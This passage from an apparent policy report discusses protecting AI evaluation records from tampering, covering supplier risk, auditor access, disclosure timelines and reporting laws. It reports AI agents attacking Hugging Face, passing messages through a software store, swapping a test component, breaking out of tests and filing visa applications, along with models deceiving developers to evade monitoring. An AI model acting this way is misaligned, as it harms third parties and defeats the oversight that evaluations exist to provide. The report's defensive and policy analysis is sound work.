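Protected hardware is meant for cases where the evaluator doesn't trust the machine's owner. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that keeps its data encrypted, even from the people who run the computer, and can issue a signed statement of what code it is running. An evaluator could use one to check that the developer hadn't changed the grader, and the developer could use it to keep the evaluator from copying the weights. Tlaie and Farrell thought this the most promising way to protect the inputs to a remote evaluation, but were unsure whether it could handle models with billions of parameters.

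Anthropic considered studying whether it could use such hardware throughout its research, then chose two other security projects. The hardware also has limits that better engineering won't remove entirely. It can confirm that the approved grader ran, but not that the grader works well. An attacker may also be able to infer what happens inside the hardware from its timing or power use, which is the elite attack in Tlaie and Farrell's list.

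### Suppliers, and what two evaluators have in common

Anthropic's 2024 plans for software suppliers included scanning every outside package before use and requiring a record of where and how it was built. Both measures would help against a package that an impostor had altered in transit. They are less reliable when the attacker takes over the genuine project, as happened to LiteLLM, because the malicious version then comes from the expected source and a scanner may not detect it yet. One malicious version of LiteLLM was online for about two hours, so an evaluator that waited a day before installing any update would have avoided it. Waiting would also delay urgent security fixes by a day.

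Checking a supplier's people is harder. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about.

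A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes this as an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Nobody has suggested sabotage, but someone who deliberately disabled a safeguard for one group of users might have gone undetected for just as long. Supplier checks that rely on a vendor's own screening would not have kept that person out.

Developers often count on a second evaluator to catch what the first misses. How much this helps depends on what the two have in common, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose that each of two evaluators has a 5% chance that somebody compromises its work without anyone noticing. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both fail is

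0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

Now suppose that four of each evaluator's five percentage points come from a supplier that both of them use. An attacker who compromises the supplier compromises both evaluators at once. Each evaluator also has a separate risk of about 1.04% when the supplier is sound, which keeps its total at 5%. The chance that both fail is then

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104² ≈ 4%

If two evaluators each have a 5% risk of failure, and most of that risk comes from a shared supplier, the chance that both fail can be about 4%. This is 16 times as high as it would be if their risks were independent, although neither evaluator is individually less secure. Hiring a third evaluator that uses the same supplier would leave the chance that all of them fail at about 4%, while hiring an independent one with the same 5% risk would reduce it to about 0.2%. Spending money on the supplier's security would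 also reduce the joint risk more than spending it on either evaluator's, since halving the supplier's risk would nearly halve the chance of a joint failure.

A compromised supplier doesn't always lead to a false result, because the attacker still has to use the access. The true figures are also unknown. But two evaluators that have never worked together may still rent machines from the same cloud company, install the same library to connect to models and use the same AI model as a grader. Irregular's faulty scenario affected tests at at least three competing developers. A developer should therefore ask its evaluators for a list of their suppliers before it seeks an independent second opinion.

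### What SL4 would take

The reviews reported in December put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three, which is at least one level below the security that Anthropic recommends for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly do that as soon as early 2027. Its broadest security goal, to make most of the improvements on an internal list, has a target date of 1 July 2027. The company expects to have met most of its published goals by the time such models arrive, but on these dates the models could arrive first. This may be partly why it delayed its next model.

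Anthropic's most ambitious work is a small prototype of its research systems under extreme security, including networks with no connection to the outside. The company's goal was to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers, which is close to RAND's description of SL5. In May, Anthropic moved the initial study's deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that its staff could work on more immediate improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

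By October the company was more hopeful. It had listed the controls it would need, started using some of them and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had mostly tested how much isolation would slow its researchers, and had given less attention to the physical security such a site would require. It later added goals for the security of its own data centres.

Anthropic says it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy during the drive that began in April, and paused most new product features. It says most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. That is a considerable effort for a company racing its competitors, but small compared with the thousand people and several years that RAND assigns to a single top-priority operation by a leading state.

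Whether other developers will spend as much may depend on who requires them to. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and then compared four approaches for AI developers.

| Approach | Expected security | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
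|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforced by a new federal institute | High | High | Heavy |
| Security as a condition of federal contracts | Medium | Medium | Moderate |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

Mitch and colleagues credit only the first approach with defending against states. It would include inspections and break-in attempts by government testers. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the summary of their findings doesn't give a cost for any of the four approaches. The White House accord belongs nearer the bottom of the table than the top because it is unenforceable and lets each company choose its auditor.

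Mitch and colleagues think that even under self-regulation, the government could share intelligence with developers and give them more access to its penetration testers and staff vetting. Small evaluators could benefit from that help even more than developers, because they have fewer security staff and face some of the same attackers. But an evaluator that relied on the government to vet its employees would be less independent of the government, which has an interest in its findings.

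### Tight security and deep access

Many of these defences restrict access to a developer's systems, but a thorough evaluation requires giving some outsiders access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information isn't enough to determine whether a developer is safe, because much of the relevant detail is legitimately confidential. They want independent auditors to interview staff and to see model internals, training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power. The auditors would also examine the developer's information security, including its protection against theft and tampering.

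Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but they would need access to almost everything that a spy would want. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say that the top two are not yet feasible.

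The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and influence from more auditing. But their comparison with other industries is fair, since companies routinely open their confidential records to financial auditors, possible buyers and penetration testers under strict terms.

Developers have reason to be cautious about giving reviewers access, since a thief could steal trade secrets from a reviewer's computer. Anthropic and OpenAI sought control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing such secrets. Evaluators reply that limited access restricts what they can find. Tlaie and Farrell compare testing a model only through its answers to doing biology without a microscope. They add that confidentiality agreements must not silence whistleblowers, which developers could otherwise do in the name of security.

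Under Anthropic's rules, an external reviewer of one of its risk reports receives the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. Anthropic states that it won't redact material merely to reduce the risk of a leak. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment, so during a full review an outside organisation could hold an almost complete copy for a month. Full external review is mandatory when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, can also require a public or private review of all or part of a report.

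Anthropic selects reviewers for their expertise, their incentives to be candid and their freedom from conflicts of interest. These criteria don't cover how well a reviewer can protect the report. This gap is the easiest to close, because a developer could require minimum security standards, or lend the reviewer a locked-down computer, without restricting what the reviewer reads or concludes.

Brundage and colleagues suggest two ways to give auditors access while protecting sensitive material. A few members of the audit team could inspect the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict agreement, or an AI model could summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The second option protects secrets but weakens integrity, because anyone who can alter the summarising model can change what the auditors learn. The auditors would at least need to choose the model themselves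 and check some of its summaries against the originals.

METR's team works on Anthropic's premises and uses its hardware, so an outsider would have to get past Anthropic's defences to read the team's notes. But whoever administers that hardware could probably read or alter the notes too, and an evaluator needs some protection from the company it judges. Keeping a full copy at METR's own offices would solve this problem but would give attackers a second target.

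As a compromise, Anthropic could keep the notes and send METR only their hashes each day. If anyone later changed a note, its hash would no longer match the one METR held, and a thief who broke into METR would find nothing readable. The hashes would also help if somebody leaked a forged finding, because an independent referee could privately check the genuine document against its hash. They would not help against the leak of a genuine early draft, which would also match its hash.

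## What is disclosed, to whom and when

When a record's hash no longer matches, the developer knows that somebody has changed the record and must decide whom to tell. The owner of an affected system, the police, a competing developer and the public need different facts, and some disclosures do harm if made too early.

### Four audiences

Affected parties need to hear first, because they can limit the damage. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access keys, although the company was still working out whose data the intruder had seen. If someone altered an evaluation, the affected parties would be the model's developer and the evaluator that put its name to the result. They would need to know which records had changed, and when, so they could regrade the transcripts or repeat the test.

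Authorities need undisturbed evidence, and they may recognise an intruder from another case. They may also want to keep the incident secret, as Dutch officials did for almost six months with the operation against the OPCW.

Other developers and evaluators mainly need technical details, such as the accounts an intruder used, so that they can search their own logs. OpenAI and Hugging Face used such details to connect their investigations, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files that OpenAI's agents had left on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

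The public needs to know whether a published result still holds, and it needs enough dates to judge how the company behaved. It rarely needs to know the intruder's methods. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI published a full timeline about a month later.

An early announcement that one score was altered can warn the intruder, who may then delete the traces of other alterations. A developer therefore has good reason to copy its logs and close every known way in before it says anything in public. This risk is a weaker reason to withhold the finding from the evaluator, because the evaluator may hold the only untouched copy of the records.

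Announcements can also expose unfixed weaknesses. OpenAI (2026) dealt with this by disclosing details in stages. Its first notice, on 21 July, mentioned only a flaw in third-party software, and an update a week later named the product. Cathedral notified the makers of the office software it had exploited, but their names remain secret for security reasons, according to Inc. Russia. Detection methods need similar protection, because if a developer explains that a decoy report caught an intruder, the next intruder will look out for decoys.

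Naming the wrong culprit could do the most damage. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) thought the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. For five days after Hugging Face's notice, the public did not know whose model was responsible. A confident guess then that it was Chinese could have started such a crisis over an accident in an American company's test.

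### How long disclosure took in 2026

| Case | Event | Discovery | Private notice | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face by about 13 July; OpenAI on 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three test break-ins | April, for the earliest | 23 and 24 July | Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July | 30 July |
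| Anthropic's fourth test break-in | January | After the July review | Date unknown | September |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Date unknown | 28 July | The institute told OpenAI by 4 August | 4 August |
| Visa applications submitted by an Anthropic model | May and August | Late September | Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October | 9 October |
| Attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Date unknown | Transluce told the Canadian government on 28 September | By 10 October |
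| Cathedral's access to Anthropic | By early October | Anthropic's monitoring noticed part of it before Cathedral's report | Cathedral told Anthropic in early October | 26 October, in the *Washington Post* |

The visa and Canadian cases come from the autumn's reviews of what models had done online. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model filled in 20 visa applications on a public State Department form. The department processed none of them.

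Anthropic and the AI Security Institute each published within about two weeks of finding a problem, but finding it usually took much longer. Sophos, a security company, praised Anthropic for auditing its own test runs in July and publishing the result, but said the timeline left room for improvement. *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* (Rigsby) reports that the audit missed a fourth break-in, from January. In these cases, better monitoring could have led to disclosure months earlier, while stricter publication deadlines would have saved only days.

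The length of a delay also depends on when the count begins. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counted from the attack. OpenAI counts from 20 July, when its staff connected the agents with the attack and told Hugging Face the same day. OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd traffic, and OpenAI's responders traced it to agents that were using a software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. If a legal deadline runs from discovery, a company has some freedom to decide which of these days counts as the discovery.

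These cases were fairly easy to disclose because most of the intruders were models or invited researchers, and alerting them was not a concern. A hostile operation against evaluation records would probably take longer to become public, as OpenAI's 2023 break-in did.

The public learned of Cathedral's break-in from a newspaper that had obtained the start-up's own report. Anthropic had informed federal officials, but nobody has said whether it planned to tell anyone else. A company that leaves publication to others also lets them choose what to emphasize. Infobae pointed out that Cathedral sells cybersecurity services, so an alarming report is good advertising.

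Irregular has been the least forthcoming. Martin (2026) reported on 7 August, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that the company would not say whether its faulty scenario had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and that there were "no current open issues", but would not explain whether that referred to faulty settings or to undisclosed attacks. Irregular later wrote that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment before publishing its own account. Contractors often owe their clients such discretion, but it means that readers of another developer's safety report can't tell whether the same scenario contributed to its scores.

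### An altered record under four sets of rules

Existing rules mostly would not require a developer to report that an intruder had secretly altered the records behind its published safety evaluation, if the intruder took no model weights and nobody was harmed.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must the developer report this case? | To whom | Deadline when a report is due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
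| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Not if a person made the changes | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Probably not | An office within the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models in force since 2 August 2025 | Not unless serious harm follows | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
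| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in effect for companies that signed it | Arguably | The AI Office | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| US securities rules | In force since December 2023 | Only if it is listed and the incident is material | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material |

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines as four kinds of event. The first two are interference with a model's weights and loss of control over a model, if either causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

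A human intruder who edits scores fits none of the four, but a model that made the same edits might fit the last. In a similar case in July, one of OpenAI's agents replaced a component of a hacking test with its own version in a shared software store, according to OpenAI's report, though OpenAI found no evidence that any test ran it. Whether the law requires a report could therefore depend on whether a person or a model made the change, which investigators may not know within 15 days.

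SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could break this rule by continuing to quote the altered score after discovering the change. It is less clear whether saying nothing and leaving an old report online would break it.

Since amendments in 2026, New York's definition of an incident has largely followed California's. The bill the state legislature passed in 2025 was broader, because it also covered critical failures of a developer's technical or administrative controls if those failures demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. A falsified evaluation might well have qualified as a failure of this kind.

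The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Altering evaluation scores does not meet this definition by itself, but it could later qualify if the developer relied on those scores to release a dangerous model and someone was seriously hurt.

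The code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to covering an altered record. Its five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches starts when a company learns that its model was involved, and lawyers could argue about whether altering a record involves the model. But signatories also agree to update the risk report they give the AI Office if they learn that their assessment was materially inaccurate. This duty fits an altered record best because it depends on whether the result is still right and doesn't require an injury.

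US securities rules cover unauthorised changes to data as well as theft, even if the data is on outside systems that a company uses. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. An altered score could meet that standard if it caused a company to withdraw its main product, but would not if nobody relied on it. The rules apply to listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta. Anthropic was still preparing to list its shares in late October, according to TechRadar.

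The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that oversees AI companies, made its own demand on 9 October, after Anthropic's visa disclosure. It said the companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and that this "is not optional". Curi and colleagues observed that the statement left the penalties for not disclosing unclear. The statement also seems to concern what models do to other people's systems, so it probably would not cover an altered record at a developer.

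The state laws and the EU Act place these duties on developers. If someone alters an outside evaluator's records and the evaluator tells no one, the developer may never discover anything it would have to report.

### Voluntary channels

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum would be a natural place to warn competitors about a compromised test. But its members are developers, so a warning wouldn't automatically reach METR or Irregular. Outsiders also can't see what the members share.

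Threat reports are public but can appear months after the events they describe. Anthropic's September report, its first since November 2025, includes operations it had disrupted as early as December 2025. Anthropic says it also shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, which is presumably faster. The public reports concern people who misuse Claude. An intrusion into Anthropic's own evaluation systems would be a different kind of case and more embarrassing to publish.

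A published risk report could include a short statement on whether anyone had compromised the evidence behind it. Risk reports are published too rarely to serve as a warning, but readers look there for evaluation scores, so a correction in the report would reach those readers.

Developers can also ask outsiders to investigate. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI commissioned METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to analyse what its agents had done. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the alert of 27 June or the response of 19 and 20 July, so the reviewers could not judge how well OpenAI had handled the warnings. An independent review is more useful to the public if the reviewers can choose the dates.

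Companies that pay outside researchers to report flaws get good information, but they may not share it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, all three companies paid for reports of flaws in their AI agents without publishing an advisory. An evaluator that runs an older version of such an agent may never learn that it is exposed.

Criminals also use bug bounty programmes. Anthropic's threat report describes a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters gang who claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. He also seems to have searched submitted bug reports for information about his targets. A developer should therefore check what else a researcher did during an intrusion, even if the bug report is accurate and polite.

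Anthropic already sets deadlines for disclosing flaws it finds in other people's software. If attackers are using a flaw, Anthropic aims to publish it within seven days and may allow seven more if the maintainer is working on a fix. A compromised evaluation needs a similar deadline, with the evaluator or developer taking the maintainer's role.

### A duty to tell each other

Developers and evaluators could write a duty to report suspected compromises to each other into their contracts without waiting for a new law. In a workable version, either side would notify the other within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect a compromise that could affect a published result. The notice would identify the test, the records and the period in doubt, but wouldn't have to name a suspect. The two sides would then regrade the stored transcripts or repeat the test, and publish a correction if the result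 changed.

The main argument for this rule is that each side often holds evidence the other needs. An evaluator knows which version of a test it meant to run, while the developer may have the only complete log of what the model did. The argument is stronger when developers share a contractor. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents at other developers, but the rule would have required it to warn every customer whose published results might depend on the scenario, which it could have done without naming the others. Irregular itself has called for clearer ways for organisations to coordinate, including a framework for sharing transcripts that is agreed in advance.

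False alarms would be common, but checking them would be manageable. Suppose that an evaluator sends a notice whenever it suspects tampering, and that one suspicion in five is correct. If checking each notice takes two days, the two sides do about ten days of work for every altered result they find. That is reasonable for a result that decides whether a company releases a model but too much for a minor test, so the rule should apply only to results that a developer has cited in a release decision or a public report.

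Lawyers will object that a notice is an admission. Schneier asked why the US government wasn't charging OpenAI under its computer crime law, and the companies involved in Irregular's accidents did not answer Martin's questions about possible legal action. A promise not to use the notices in court would encourage people to send them, but it could also protect a company that had been careless. Protecting only the fact that someone gave notice promptly would leave the underlying conduct open to challenge.

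Notices could also be abused. A developer that disliked a result could claim tampering, and a failed model might then stay in use during the dispute. To prevent this, the original result should stand until a check finds a difference, unless that result was the basis for releasing the model. An evaluator would need similar protection from a developer that used a notice as an excuse to end the evaluator's contract.

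The culprit may read the notice, especially if he works for the recipient, so each side could name two contacts in advance, one outside the evaluation team. The rule might also discourage evaluators from looking for tampering, since nobody has to report what they haven't found. It would work better alongside a duty to keep logs and check samples of them.

The case for warning the other party privately is strong, because they can act on it. Telling the public within 72 hours would often mean announcing a suspicion before anyone had tested it. A public notice could wait until the check is complete, but for no more than perhaps 30 days, so that a doubtful result doesn't stay in circulation just because the investigation is inconclusive.

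### Wording a disclosure when the culprit is unknown

Investigators can often tell what an intrusion changed before they know who did it or why. A notice should therefore begin with what changed and whether the published result is still valid, and treat the intruder's identity and motive as separate questions. Investigators may know which account made a change but not who was using it. Even if they identify that person, they may not know who paid them.

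Hugging Face's first notice did much of this well. The company described what the intruder had reached and said that it was still checking for effects on customers and did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model without restrictions. The models turned out to be OpenAI's, including an unreleased prototype, running with their safeguards deliberately reduced for a test. A short list of possibilities can mislead readers even when it is clearly labelled as uncertain. Hugging Face also wrote of an "attacker" running a "campaign", which suggested a hostile purpose that nobody has since found.

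Transluce handled the attempts on the Canadian archives differently. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) quotes the group as writing, "We do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI". Transluce added that the tactics matched earlier activity it had attributed to OpenAI's agents. This showed readers the basis for the suspicion. It also linked OpenAI to an unproven accusation, which is easier to justify when the evidence could help OpenAI search its own records.

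An intruder's skill is no longer good evidence that a state was involved. Anthropic's investigators found that one person using AI could run a campaign that until recently would have needed a skilled team. Calling an intruder "sophisticated" can lead readers to suspect a government, so a notice should describe the technique instead, or not mention skill at all.

The phrase "no evidence" also needs explaining. In April, The Next Web reported Anthropic's statement that there was currently no evidence that the unauthorised use of Mythos had gone beyond a contractor's systems. Anthropic was still investigating at the time, and even a finished search can miss something, as its July review did. Readers can judge such a statement better if they know which records the company searched, for which dates, and whether any were missing.

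For the altered evaluation, an adequate first notice might read as follows, with invented details:

> On 3 March our staff found that 40 of the 400 scores behind our January report were wrong. Someone changed them from fail to pass on 12 January. We do not know who did this or why, and we have not ruled out a mistake by an employee. We regraded the original transcripts and lowered the model's pass rate from 62% to 52%. We searched the access records from December onwards and found no other changes. Earlier records no longer exist. We have told the evaluator and will update this notice by 17 March.

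The notice would probably need correcting. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that changes to an account are acceptable if the author dates them, because readers can then see what the company knew at each stage. OpenAI did this with its notice of 21 July, leaving the original text in place and adding dated updates above it. In one update, it explained that the "pre-release model" in the original was a research prototype it had never intended to release.
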